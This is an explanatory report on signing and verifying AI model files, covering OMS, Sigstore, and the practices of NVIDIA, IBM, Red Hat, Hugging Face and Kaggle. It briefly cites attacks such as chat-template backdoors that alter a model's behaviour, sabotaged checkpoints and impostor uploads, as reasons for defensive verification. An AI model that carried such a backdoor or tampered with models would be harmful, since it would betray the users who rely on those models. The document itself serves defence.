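# Adoption of Model Signing on Hubs, Vendor Catalogs and Model Loaders

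## What is a signed model, and where can the signature be checked?

A signed AI model comes with a small extra file that lets anyone who downloads the model check who released it and whether its files have changed since. The idea comes from ordinary software. Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). A comparable tool for models had its first stable release only in April 2025.

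### What a downloaded model consists of

A model that people download is usually a folder of files. A typical example is IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, a language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In June 2026 its folder was 17.6 GB. Nearly all of that was weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, split over four files. The much smaller files included an 803-byte configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works with), and a 6.1 kB chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. The signature was an 11.1 kB file called model.sig.

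Some folders also contain code. The blog post *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains that the configuration file holds settings but does not fully define how the model computes. A program therefore has to interpret the weights. The user's software usually includes that program already, but sometimes the publisher supplies it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%).

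The chat template needs protection as well as the weights. It is a small program that runs on every request, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that altering it can change a model's behavior without changing the weights.

Many parties handle these files between training and use. Google (2025) describes three stages: one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into an application. These teams are often at different companies. Between stages, the model usually sits on a hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where many parties publish, or in a vendor catalog, which one company controls. Third parties also make quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Finally, a loading library reads the files into memory. In larger installations, a serving platform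 deploys the model across a cluster of machines and uses it to answer requests.

Things have gone wrong at more than one of these points, in ways nobody can detect by reading the weights. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gave two examples in the OpenSSF podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). Interns sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a saved checkpoint, and security researchers uploaded malicious models under the Llama name to show that a familiar name is no reason to trust a model.

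### Digests, checksum checks and signatures

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing a single byte of the file changes the digest. A checksum check compares the digest of the file on disk with an expected one.

Checking a file against an expected digest works very well for detecting a corrupted download. Its protection against an attacker depends on where the expected digest came from. If the digest is on the same page as the file, whoever can replace one can probably replace the other. Pinning, which means fixing in advance the exact digest or revision to accept, removes that weakness. However, a pinned hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone pinned them. It cannot show whether they were ever the right bytes, as Nesbitt (2026) points out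 in *Signing is for the bad days*.

Some tools check digests but not signatures. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents one that records a model's digest and the software versions on the machine, then checks both again before the model loads. This is useful, but Dhekne notes that it does not replace authentication of the publisher.

To sign a model, the publisher uses a private key to compute a value, called a signature, from the model's content. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made from that content with that private key. An attacker who controls the whole hub can rewrite every file and digest on it, but cannot produce a new signature from the publisher without the private key.

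The protection a signature gives depends on who signs. Some software registries sign whatever their users upload. Nesbitt notes that such a signature protects against a tampered mirror, but that a release pushed with a stolen login gets the same signature as a genuine one. The same would be true of a hub that automatically signed every uploaded model.

Signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA and IBM. A publisher can sign a bad model, or one that somebody tampered with before it was signed.

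### A worked example

A model might consist of three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors (safetensors is a common format for weights). The publisher's tool computes a digest for each file and writes the file names and digests into a list called the manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores it with the signature in model.sig.

One signature therefore covers the whole folder. If each file were signed separately, users could combine signed files that the publisher never meant to go together, as the software company Red Hat explains in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

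Now suppose that someone edits config.json on the hub, and a user downloads the folder and runs the verification. The tool works in two steps, which the documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) sets out. It checks the signature on the manifest, then computes the digests of the downloaded files afresh and compares them with the signed ones. With invented digests, cut to four characters, the comparison looks like this:

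| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e | b604 | mismatch |
| tokenizer.json | 29fa | 29fa | match |
| model.safetensors | e83d | e83d | match |

The signature check passes because nobody changed the manifest, but the digest comparison fails, and one mismatch is enough to reject the model. Red Hat ran a similar test in April 2025, signing an IBM model and then deleting its config.json. Verification stopped with the error "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature was still valid and it was the files that no longer matched the manifest.

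A more careful attacker would also replace 7c1e with b604 in the manifest. The digests would then agree, but the signature check would fail because the publisher signed a different list. If the attacker also signs the new manifest with their own key, everything in the folder is consistent, and the only thing wrong is that the signer is not the publisher.

A user has to tell the verification tool which signer identity to expect, meaning the key, certificate or login that should have produced the signature. To verify IBM's Granite models, for example, the user follows IBM's *Signature verification* page and enters a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. The check gives no protection if the user copies those details from a page that the attacker controls.

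A signature check that confirms the publisher's identity can still accept the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model by the same publisher. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore proposes that the checker also specify the model's name and, where possible, its version.

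### The OMS format

The file in this example follows OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable release of the signing tool on April 4, 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). The format got its name and its own specification that June, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a format any software could implement. Version 1.1 of the tool followed in October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon.

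An OMS signature is detached, meaning it is stored in its own file beside the model, so it works with any model format without repackaging. The signer can use a bare key, a certificate that ties a key to a named holder, or keyless signing.

The project recommends keyless signing, in which the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, then issues a certificate tied to that login. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, which is long enough to sign, and the signer can discard the private key afterwards. A transparency log, a public record that accepts only additions, keeps an entry for each signing. Verifiers use that entry to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

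With this scheme, publishers don't have to protect a signing key for years, but its security depends on expired certificates being unusable for new signatures. *No, not RSA-2048*, a December 3, 2026 post by the security company Chainguard, describes a bug that broke this assumption and let anyone with one stolen login token keep signing indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on November 22, the day Chainguard reported the bug.

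### Where a check can happen

A signature check can detect changes made to a model between signing and the check, but not changes made later. Most of the disagreement about where to verify stems from this limit.

The hub can verify the signature when the publisher uploads the files. This detects tampering in transit, and the hub can show the result as a badge on the model's page. The hub can also check the files again while they are in storage, which would reveal tampering there unless the intruder had also taken over the checking system.

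A check at download also covers the hub and the network. It is the earliest check made by the party who will run the model, so that party no longer has to rely on the hub's report that the signature is valid.

Companies that run models on many machines often use Kubernetes, which manages software packaged as containers. A Kubernetes cluster can have an admission controller, which approves or refuses each workload before it starts. The controller can check a container image's signature because the request can name the image by its digest. But a helper program usually fetches the model after the controller has decided, Kliukovkin explains, so the controller often cannot check the model. Either the helper program has to check it, or the model has to be packaged as a container image that the cluster itself fetches.

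The last chance to check the signature is just before the loading library reads the files into memory. Verification at this point would also catch changes made on the user's own disk, and users wouldn't have to run a separate command. In an OpenSSF podcast released in July 2026, Maruseac said such checks might come to frameworks like PyTorch. Each check has to read the whole model, which takes a while for large models.

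### Who should check, according to CoSAI

CoSAI, whose governing board approved the paper on September 29, 2025, assigns responsibilities to each party. Whoever produces a model should sign it as early as possible, ideally right after training and at the latest when uploading it to a hub, because an insider could alter it before it is signed. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes someone else's model should also sign the result, because it is a new model.

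Users should verify a model's signature immediately after download and ideally again just before loading. They should check that the signer's identity is trusted under their organization's policy before checking the files.

Hubs should also verify signatures at some point between upload and download, and may reject models that have an invalid signature or files not listed in the manifest. But CoSAI thinks this adds little for users, who ought to verify models themselves anyway. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the post that introduced version 1.0 of the signing project, is less strict and lets users choose between verifying a model and trusting the hub to have done it. CoSAI's position is stronger where security is the main concern, since a compromised hub can display a verification badge on any model, but the badge may be enough for a hobbyist.

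Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model only for users who verify signatures and refuse unsigned models. CoSAI's paper overstates the protection when it says signing completely eliminates this risk. Two of the paper's five editors worked at Google and one at NVIDIA, companies that helped create OMS, so its preference for that format is unsurprising. Its advice on where to check signatures applies to any format.

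### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When a company announces support for model signing, it could mean that the publisher signed the model, that users can verify the signature, that someone actually does verify it, or that the software refuses the model if the check fails. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

PyPI, the Python package registry, accepted PGP signatures for years but stopped in May 2023 because, according to Nesbitt, almost nobody could verify them. A model.sig would be similarly hard to verify if its publisher never stated which identity to expect. RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, has a signing scheme that permits verification, but the installer checks signatures only if the user passes a special option, and the project's own guide describes the scheme as rarely used.

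For models, Kliukovkin saw the gap in July 2026 at the serving stage. Publishers were signing models, as NVIDIA did in its catalog, but anyone who wanted to enforce those signatures when serving a model still had to set up the check by hand. Counting signature files on a hub would not show any of this.

Enforcement also varies in strictness. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, an open-source serving platform, includes a mode that runs the check and reports any failure but starts the model anyway. This may help a company that is still finding out which of its models are signed, but Kliukovkin says it does not guarantee integrity. The strict mode fails closed, meaning it refuses the model whenever it cannot complete the check, even if only the signature file is missing. It treats a missing signature as a failure because an attacker who can alter a model in storage can just as easily delete the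 model.sig file beside it.

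## Which vendors sign the models in their catalogs?

NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat all release signed models and explain how to check them. NVIDIA makes the broadest promise, to sign every NVIDIA model it publishes in its catalog. IBM signs Granite models on Hugging Face and calls the feature experimental. Red Hat also distributes Granite and signs the container images that hold it.

### NVIDIA's NGC Catalog

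The NGC Catalog is NVIDIA's collection of software for its graphics processors. It holds containers, pretrained models and supporting code, some of it from outside software companies. NVIDIA has signed all its container images in the catalog since July 2023, before it began signing models.

NVIDIA's 2025 announcement, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, dates the start of model signing to March 2025, a few weeks before the first stable release of the OMS tool. NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*, as of November 16, 2026, gives April 2025. The root certificate that users check the signatures against became valid on March 7, 2025, which fits March better.

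NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, about the latest point CoSAI's paper allows. CoSAI suggests signing both after training and at publication, so that any change made in between would be detectable.

The catalog's website shows a "Signed" badge next to each signed version of a model. The command-line tool has a "Has Signed Version" column, which reads True if the model has one. The signature is a detached OMS file that the user downloads separately.

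### Checking an NVIDIA model, step by step

NVIDIA's worked example is DashCamNet, a 5.24 MB model that detects cars in images. The user goes through five steps:

1. Install the OpenSSF tool with `pip install model-signing`. NVIDIA recommends comparing the package with a known digest first, which guards against a counterfeit or altered copy of the tool.
2. Download the model with `ngc registry model download-version`, followed by its name and version. In the example this fetches four files.
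3. Download the signature with `ngc registry model download-version-signature` and the same name and version. It arrives as a file called result.sigstore.
4. Download NVIDIA's public certificate from the catalog's programming interface.
5. Run `model_signing verify certificate`, giving the locations of the model, the signature and the certificate. If all is well, the tool prints "Verification succeeded".

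The last command needs the word `certificate`, which is missing from NVIDIA's announcement and from the general form of the command in the user guide, although the example just below that general form is correct. Without the word, the tool defaults to keyless signing and requires a login identity, so anyone who copies the shorter command will probably get an error even if the model's signature is valid.

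The procedure is longer for NIM, NVIDIA's line of ready-made containers for running models. A NIM container downloads its weights from the catalog, and the version depends on its profile, a particular configuration of the model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, written for NIM 2.0.2, explains that the user must find the profile's 64-character ID and look up the catalog version in a file inside the container before downloading the matching signature. In the example for Llama 3.1 70B, the version is `bf16-tool-calling-fix`.

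These instructions also tell the user to download the model again into a new folder and verify that copy, which is roughly 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The copy that the container runs gets only NIM's own checksum check. An administrator could point the tool at the container's copy instead, but the instructions don't cover that.

NVIDIA is stricter about agent skills, which are packages of instructions and supporting files for AI agents, than about models. It distributes skills through the same catalog with two signatures, one on the package and one on the skill inside it. In November 2026 the user guide required users to check the package before unpacking it and the skill before installing it, and to stop if either check failed. For models, the guide only explained how to verify the signature.

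### How complete is the signing?

NVIDIA has described in different ways how much of its catalog it signs. The 2025 announcement says the company signs all the models it publishes in the catalog. CoSAI's paper repeats the claim in a short passage on NVIDIA, the paper's only case study. The passage reads as the company's own account and gives no count.

NVIDIA is more cautious in the security white paper for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its paid software suite. In a December 2025 copy, it wrote that it had "started signing models", with complete coverage as the "eventual goal". The weaker claim about models may well have been deliberate, since the same white paper states without qualification that all NVIDIA container images in the catalog are signed, but the wording could also have been out of date.

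According to the user guide in November 2026, all NVIDIA models published in the catalog are signed "beginning in April 2025". This commits NVIDIA to signing new releases but leaves unclear whether it also signed older ones.

As of August 2026, NVIDIA had signed some versions of at least two car-detection models in its catalog. Its *DashCamNet* page listed nine versions, four with the "Signed" badge, and its *TrafficCamNet* page listed seven, two with the badge. The signed versions dated from 2023 and 2024, and the unsigned ones from 2021 and 2022.

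So every signed version on these pages is older than NVIDIA's signing program. NVIDIA must have retroactively signed only some of its older versions. This would reconcile the company's statements, because it could be signing everything new while still working toward signing the whole catalog.

Two pages are a very small sample, and neither lists a version from after April 2025, so they can't be used to test the main promise. There appears to be no public count for the whole catalog.

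The signing rate depends on whether one counts models or versions. The "Has Signed Version" column should read True for both models, since each has at least one signed version. The rate here is therefore two out of two by model, but only 6 out of 16 by version. The difference matters to a company that still runs a 2022 version of DashCamNet, because that version has no signature to check.

Signing an old model also gives less protection than signing a new one. The oldest signed version of DashCamNet dates from September 2023, about a year and a half before NVIDIA began signing models. Its signature can reveal changes made after NVIDIA signed it, but not changes made while it was in the catalog unsigned.

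NGC is closer to a vendor catalog than a hub, although NVIDIA describes it as the first major model hub to offer signing. This makes signing easier, because NVIDIA can add a step to its own publishing process, whereas a hub has to persuade thousands of independent publishers to sign. NVIDIA's promise to sign covers only its own releases, not those of the other companies that publish in the catalog. Google's Kaggle, an open hub, is also adopting the OMS signing format, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop it.

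### What an NVIDIA signature on a Llama model means

The screenshot of the "Signed" badge in NVIDIA's announcement shows a 131.43 GB version of Llama 3.1, a model created by Meta. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it confirms that these are the files NVIDIA released, but not that they are the files Meta released. NVIDIA notes on its page for the Llama 3.1 70B container that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA".

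NVIDIA's files can differ from Meta's for legitimate reasons. The version name `bf16-tool-calling-fix` suggests that NVIDIA changed something, perhaps only a template or a setting, but users can't tell from the signature what changed.

To link the two releases, Meta would have to sign its model, and NVIDIA would have to include a reference to Meta's version in what it signs. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and considers it more mature than protecting a single set of files, which is all that NVIDIA's documented procedure does. That may be enough for a company with an NVIDIA support contract, since it already relies on NVIDIA for the rest of its software. But a researcher who needs to confirm that the weights are Meta's would have to compare the files with Meta's own release.

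NVIDIA's white paper describes model signing as also embedding information about a model's development, such as the sources of its training data. The announcement, however, describes this metadata as optional and intended to allow for future extensions. A signed model in the catalog therefore may not come with a signed record of how NVIDIA or another developer trained it.

### Where the certificate comes from

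In the fourth step of the verification procedure, the user downloads the certificate from the same service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who took over that service could supply a forged signature and a matching certificate, and the tool would still print "Verification succeeded".

Users can protect themselves fairly easily by comparing the root certificate they download with the full copy in NVIDIA's user guide, which is on a separate documentation site. They can then save the certificate, which is valid until February 2055, and use it for every later check. But NVIDIA's instructions never tell users to make this comparison, and a script that follows the instructions literally will download the certificate again each time.

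Certificates have another disadvantage compared with keyless signing, because the OMS tool records a signing event in Sigstore's transparency log only when the signer uses Sigstore. If a thief obtained NVIDIA's signing key, NVIDIA could not count on a public log to reveal the forged signatures. But checking against a saved certificate doesn't depend on an outside login service, which suits companies that run models on isolated networks.

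### IBM's Granite models

IBM publishes its Granite models on Hugging Face, which it doesn't control. The signature, model.sig, is in the same folder as the weights, so the user gets both in one download.

IBM uses keyless signing with its own login service instead of Google's, GitHub's or Microsoft's. The expected signer is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. IBM's command doesn't specify a private Sigstore installation, so the tool uses the public one. The public installation's log gives IBM the safeguard that NVIDIA lacks.

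IBM also publishes the signer's identity on its own website, separately from the model files on Hugging Face. An attacker who controlled the Granite page on Hugging Face could replace both the weights and model.sig, but a user who took the identity from IBM's site would still detect the forgery. NVIDIA's procedure gives this protection only if the user compares the certificate with the printed one.

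An authentic model can fail verification if its weights haven't been downloaded. IBM's instructions, which install version 1.1.1 of the tool, are for users who copied the model with Git, a program for tracking changes to files. Git often handles very large files through an extension called Git LFS, which can leave a short text file in place of each weights file until the user requests the real one. The tool would then compute the digest of the text file, which would not match the digest of the weights. IBM therefore has the user run three Git LFS commands first to make sure that the weights have been downloaded.

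The folder must also contain exactly what IBM signed, apart from two items that IBM's command excludes from the check. These are .git, a hidden folder that Git adds for its own records, and .gitattributes, a small file that tells Git how to treat particular files. Otherwise, they could make the check fail even though nobody had touched the model. Neither affects how the model runs, so little is lost by excluding them. A file of notes that a user adds to the folder could also make the check fail, because IBM's command would not exclude it.

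IBM warns that the feature is still under development and may change in ways that break existing uses. It presents signing as something for security-conscious users to try and comment on. In the instructions, the text calls for version 1.0.1 of the tool but the command installs 1.1.1, and the signer's email address is in lower case in the text but capitalized in the command. Unlike NVIDIA, IBM does not promise to sign every new model.

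### Red Hat's container images and signing tool

Red Hat packages Granite models as container images and distributes them through its own registry. The company's 2025 documentation for Trusted Artifact Signer, a product for signing and verifying software, uses the container image of an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 model as an example.

The user downloads Red Hat's product signing key from its customer portal and the public key of a transparency log, then checks the image with cosign, a widely used tool for container signatures. The signing key comes from a different site than the image, so an attacker who controlled only the registry could not replace both.

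Red Hat's signature covers the container image as a whole and is not in the OMS format. It authenticates Red Hat's release, just as NVIDIA's signature authenticates NVIDIA's copy of Llama. A user can't check Red Hat's image with only IBM's model.sig and IBM's identity, even if the weights inside are identical to IBM's.

Red Hat's example also identifies the image by the tag "latest". The publisher can move a tag to a new image at any time, so the image that a user verifies today may not be the one that a server downloads tomorrow. It is safer to pin the image's digest for both the check and the download, as NVIDIA's instructions for agent skills do.

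Red Hat also offers a tool that customers can use to sign their own models. When Red Hat demonstrated model signing in April 2025, it cautioned that the technology was not part of its supported products. It has since released its own package of the OpenSSF tool. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* page labels version 1.0.1 a "Tech Preview", the company's term for features that customers can try before it fully supports them.

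The package can sign a model stored in a folder or as a container image in a registry. For an image, it attaches the signature in the registry, so the user doesn't need to track a separate file. It can also compare a folder with a signed image, which helps when someone has unpacked the model before loading it. Companies that don't want to use the public Sigstore service can connect the package to their own Sigstore installation or keep the signing key on a dedicated hardware device.

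Signing with this tool takes one short command because it uses keyless signing by default. Verification has "no sensible defaults", according to the documentation, so the user has to choose the method.

Red Hat has also considered a standard process for signing the models it packages. An undated task in its issue tracker calls for a way to sign models stored as OCI artifacts or as ModelCars, which are container images that deliver a model to a serving platform. The task includes deciding how users will verify the signatures but excludes checks while the model is running.

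### The three vendors compared

The table covers only NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek also release open weights, and cloud companies run their own model catalogs. Their absence from the table doesn't mean they don't sign models.

| Publisher, with date or version | What it signs | Kind of key | How a user verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (user guide of November 2026) | Its own releases in the NGC Catalog since spring 2025, and some older versions | Certificate under NVIDIA's own root, valid until 2055 | Download the model, signature and certificate separately, then run the OpenSSF tool in certificate mode |
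| IBM (instructions for tool version 1.1.1) | Granite models on Hugging Face, as an experimental feature | Keyless, through IBM's own login service | Fetch the full weights, exclude two Git paths, then run the OpenSSF tool with IBM's email address and login service |
| Red Hat (2025 documentation) | Container images that hold Granite models | Long-lived product signing key | Download the key from the customer portal, then run cosign on the image |

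## What support for signing do the open hubs and registries offer?

Open hubs distribute models made by others, so they can either help publishers sign their models or sign the uploads themselves. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes to a model and upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file. Kaggle tried signing uploads automatically, but its upload instructions in June 2026 did not mention signing. Container registries can store a signature alongside a model once someone has created it.

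### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records each saved change as a commit with its author's name and email address. Hugging Face controls who can add commits to a repository, but Git lets those people commit under any name. As of September 2026, Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of making a commit as Elon Musk.

Publishers can prevent this kind of impersonation with GPG, a widely used signing program. The publisher creates a pair of keys, uploads the public key to their Hugging Face account, and adds the option `-S` when making a commit. The email address on the key has to match the one on the account. Hugging Face labels the commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. Unsigned commits get no label.

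Hugging Face says it built support for signed commits to tighten security for its business customers and to provide machine-learning benchmarks from a cryptographically secure source. Neither goal requires downloaders to be able to verify a whole model, and signed commits are not well suited to that.

### What the "Verified" label covers

Suppose one member of a team uploads a model's weights in an unsigned commit. A colleague then uses a signed commit to correct a spelling mistake in the model's description. The newest commit now has the "Verified" label, although the colleague may never have looked at the weights.

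Alice's signature covers more than the spelling correction. A Git commit includes a digest of the whole folder at that moment. For large weights files, the folder holds short Git LFS text files containing the digests of the real weights, so changing the weights would break the link to Alice's commit. But Alice was only vouching for a change to the description. An OMS signature makes it clearer what the signer is vouching for, because the publisher signs the release as a whole.

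Conversely, if Alice signs the commit that adds the weights and a colleague later edits the description without signing, the newest version has no label even though the weights haven't changed. A user could pin the earlier, signed revision, but would have to search the history to find it.

A commit's signature is also stored in the Git history, so anyone who downloads only the model's files has no signature to check. An OMS signature is distributed with the model, as IBM's model.sig is.

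Finally, the label depends on the security of the publisher's account. An attacker who fully controlled the account could probably add their own key and get the same label. An attacker who had stolen only an upload token couldn't sign with the publisher's key, but users would still have to notice that the label was missing or had changed.

### Why outsiders can't always repeat the check

Git's command for checking a signed commit, `git verify-commit`, needs the signer's public key. GitHub publishes each user's public keys at a predictable web address. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked for the same thing. Someone replied that Hugging Face had discussed the feature but didn't have it and had no date for adding it.

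The user had found that the website could confirm a commit's signature but the command could not. The command needed a key that Hugging Face had but the user didn't. As of September 2026, Hugging Face's guide to signing commits explained how to upload one's own key but not how to find anyone else's.

Publishers can avoid this by posting their public key on their own website or on a public key server. Otherwise, users have to trust Hugging Face's "verified" label, which shows that a commit came from the expected account only if Hugging Face is honest and uncompromised.

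### OMS signatures on Hugging Face

A publisher can upload model.sig to Hugging Face like any other file, as IBM does for Granite. A hub supports signing only if it also recognizes the file as a signature and checks it.

When the Sigstore project released version 1.0 of the signing tool, it named Hugging Face and Kaggle as hubs that could build it in. The hubs could then check signed models on arrival and sign any that arrived unsigned.

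Hugging Face does not appear to have added a feature for signing the model files it receives. In a proposal on naming signature files, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean noted that the company had no such feature as of December 2025, although the OMS roadmap included talking to it about one. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for May 28 to June 30, 2026 lists no signing feature, and in September the guide to signed commits did not mention OMS.

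This evidence is indirect, and Hugging Face could have added support during the summer or autumn of 2026. If it had not, it would have accepted an invalid model.sig, or one made for a different model, as readily as a valid one. The file's presence on a model's page is therefore not evidence that the model is authentic.

### Publishing without a stored token

Since June 8, 2026, according to Hugging Face, publishers have been able to upload from GitHub, GitLab and other CI systems without a Hugging Face access token. Many publishers upload from CI systems, which build and release software automatically. These systems used to need the token, a long-lived secret that a thief could steal and reuse. With the new method, the CI system proves which automated workflow is running, and Hugging Face accepts that proof instead.

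This approach, called trusted publishing, came to Hugging Face from software registries. It makes token theft less likely but doesn't sign anything. Some uploads still depend on tokens, including those from the service accounts that Hugging Face introduced for business customers four days later.

Trusted publishing can make signing much easier, though, because the registry already receives a verified identity with each upload. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and made attestations generally available in November 2024, according to Nesbitt. These attestations are signed statements of which workflow published a file. PyPI's standard upload tool for GitHub now creates them by default for projects that use trusted publishing.

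A registry could instead display the workflow's identity on its website. *Attestations* (2024), a post about the PyPI feature by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that users would then have to trust PyPI to report the identity honestly. PyPI can't publish the original proof, because it is a secret credential. Sigstore puts the workflow's identity in a public certificate that anyone can check. Users must likewise trust a hub that labels a commit "Verified" without publishing the signer's key.

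### The Kaggle trial, step by step

Kaggle, Google's site for data science, went further than Hugging Face by experimenting with signatures that publishers would get without doing anything. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), published in July of that year, describes the design. It works roughly as follows:

1. The publisher logs in to Kaggle and uploads a model with the usual tools.
2. Kaggle acts as an identity provider, which means that it vouches to Sigstore for which account is uploading. It does this through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons.
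3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
4. The software signs the model automatically, and Kaggle stores the signature beside it. The signing event goes into Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Kaggle verifies the signature and shows a status such as "signed" to users.
6. Users who want to check for themselves can run a notebook on Kaggle, or download the model and signature and use the OpenSSF tool.

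Only the second option in the last step is independent of Kaggle, because someone who had taken over the site could alter the notebook as well as the model.

The design also needs access controls, so that only authorized people can sign for an organization. The signature shows only which Kaggle account uploaded the model. OpenSSF's claim that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor therefore also depends on Kaggle establishing that the account belongs to Meta.

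Sigstore requires identity providers to maintain good uptime, name a contact person, and never give one user's identity to another. It recommends uptime of at least 99.9%, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. The rule against reassigning identities matters for a hub where people can give up their usernames, because if someone else could claim an abandoned name, they could sign models as its previous owner.

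A March 2025 copy of Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*, the documentation for its certificate service, lists neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face as an accepted identity provider. It does list a container registry, so there was a precedent for accepting a site that distributes files. The list may have been out of date, since Kaggle had released its signing code two months earlier.

### Did automatic signing reach Kaggle's users?

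OpenSSF's case study is inconsistent about how far the work got. It says the partners "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but it also calls the result a prototype and an experiment. The release history of kagglehub, Kaggle's Python library for downloading and uploading, is clearer.

According to Kaggle's *Changelog*, version 0.3.7 added model signing on January 31, 2025. Version 0.3.8 made signing optional on February 13 because of a dependency problem. In April, version 1.0 of the OpenSSF tool broke Kaggle's code, and the developers had to prepare a fix.

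The code was still in kagglehub in April 2026, when DepScope's *kagglehub* (2026), a page on a package-tracking site, listed the OpenSSF tool and Sigstore's library among the dependencies of version 1.0.1. They appeared with packages such as pandas that kagglehub needs only for optional features. The same page put kagglehub's downloads at about 530,000 a week, so a change to its default settings would affect many people.

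But a publisher following Kaggle's instructions in mid-2026 would not have learned that signing was possible. The guide for kagglehub 1.0.2, which Kaggle (2026) released on June 9, shows how to upload a model, choose a license and leave out unwanted files, but does not mention signatures. A plain installation requires five other packages, but not the OpenSSF tool or Sigstore's library. Through version 2.0.1, the latest in April 2026, Kaggle's *Changelog* for its separate command-line program has no entry about signing.

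Kaggle's signing support is therefore better described as a prototype than as integrated. Kaggle released working code to the public, but signing does not seem to have become a normal part of uploading. Kaggle's servers may sign models without these programs, but the documentation would then probably tell users how to check the signatures.

Claims about the trial's effects are hard to assess. SciPy's *Mihai Maruseac* (2025), a speaker's page for a scientific computing conference, includes an abstract for a talk that would describe the "transformative impact" of signing on Kaggle's community, but the abstract gives no figures. Sigstore later listed PyPI and NVIDIA's catalog, but not Kaggle, among the places that had adopted its signatures. The list was incomplete, so Kaggle's absence is only weak evidence that the trial had stalled.

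### Container registries

Some companies keep models in the container registries they already use for the rest of their software. They package each model as an OCI artifact, which has the same format as a container image, so existing image-signing tools such as cosign can sign it. ModelPack and KitOps are two projects for packaging models this way.

A registry identifies an artifact by the digest of its manifest, which lists the artifact's parts, called layers, so signing the digest covers all the layers. This manifest is separate from the one in an OMS signature. The signer can be the model's developer, a company that repackages it, or a security team that has approved it for internal use. The registry stores the signature but doesn't create it, and packaging a model as an OCI artifact doesn't sign it.

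ralphbean recommends uploading the model's files as layers and keeping signatures out of them. Each signature should be a separate artifact that points to the model, which version 1.1 of the OCI standard allows. If a signature were inside the model's artifact, adding another one later would change the artifact's digest. Anyone who had pinned the old digest would no longer be pointing to the current artifact. With separate artifacts, a security team can add its own signature months later without disturbing anyone.

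This is probably the easiest route for a company that runs everything on Kubernetes, because its clusters may already check the signatures on container images. CoSAI agrees that tools such as Notary, which also signs images, suit companies that already use Docker or Kubernetes. But it recommends OMS for general use, partly because most machine-learning developers prefer to work with a plain folder of files.

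CoSAI also argues that Notary and in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software, don't scale to large models. It gives no measurements, and the objection doesn't obviously apply to every image-signing tool. Red Hat already signs container images that hold an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. The registry requires digests of the layers anyway, so the signing tool only needs to sign a short value derived from them.

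The table compares the signing options on Hugging Face and Kaggle and in container registries. It leaves out ModelScope (a large Chinese hub), the model library of Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer), and the models Docker distributes through its own registry. Their absence doesn't mean they lack signing.

| Place, with date or version | What gets signed | Who signs | By default? |
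|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face commits (guide of September 2026) | One commit in the model's history | The publisher, with a GPG key | No |
| OMS file on Hugging Face (evidence up to September 2026) | The list of the model's files | The publisher | No, and the hub has no documented check |
| Kaggle (design of July 2025) | The list of the model's files | Software acting for the uploader's Kaggle account | Yes in the design, but optional in kagglehub since February 2025 |
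| Container registries (OCI 1.1) | The digest of the whole artifact | Whoever runs the signing tool | No |

### Should the publisher or the hub sign?

Signing by the publisher gives the stronger protection, as long as the signing key or login is independent of the hub. *Position* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues for this approach with Sigstore, partly in response to attacks that replace a model with a malicious one. But it requires every publisher to take part.

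A hub can sign every upload, including those from students and hobbyists who would never set up a signing key. But, like a package registry, it would also sign a model that an attacker uploaded through a stolen account.

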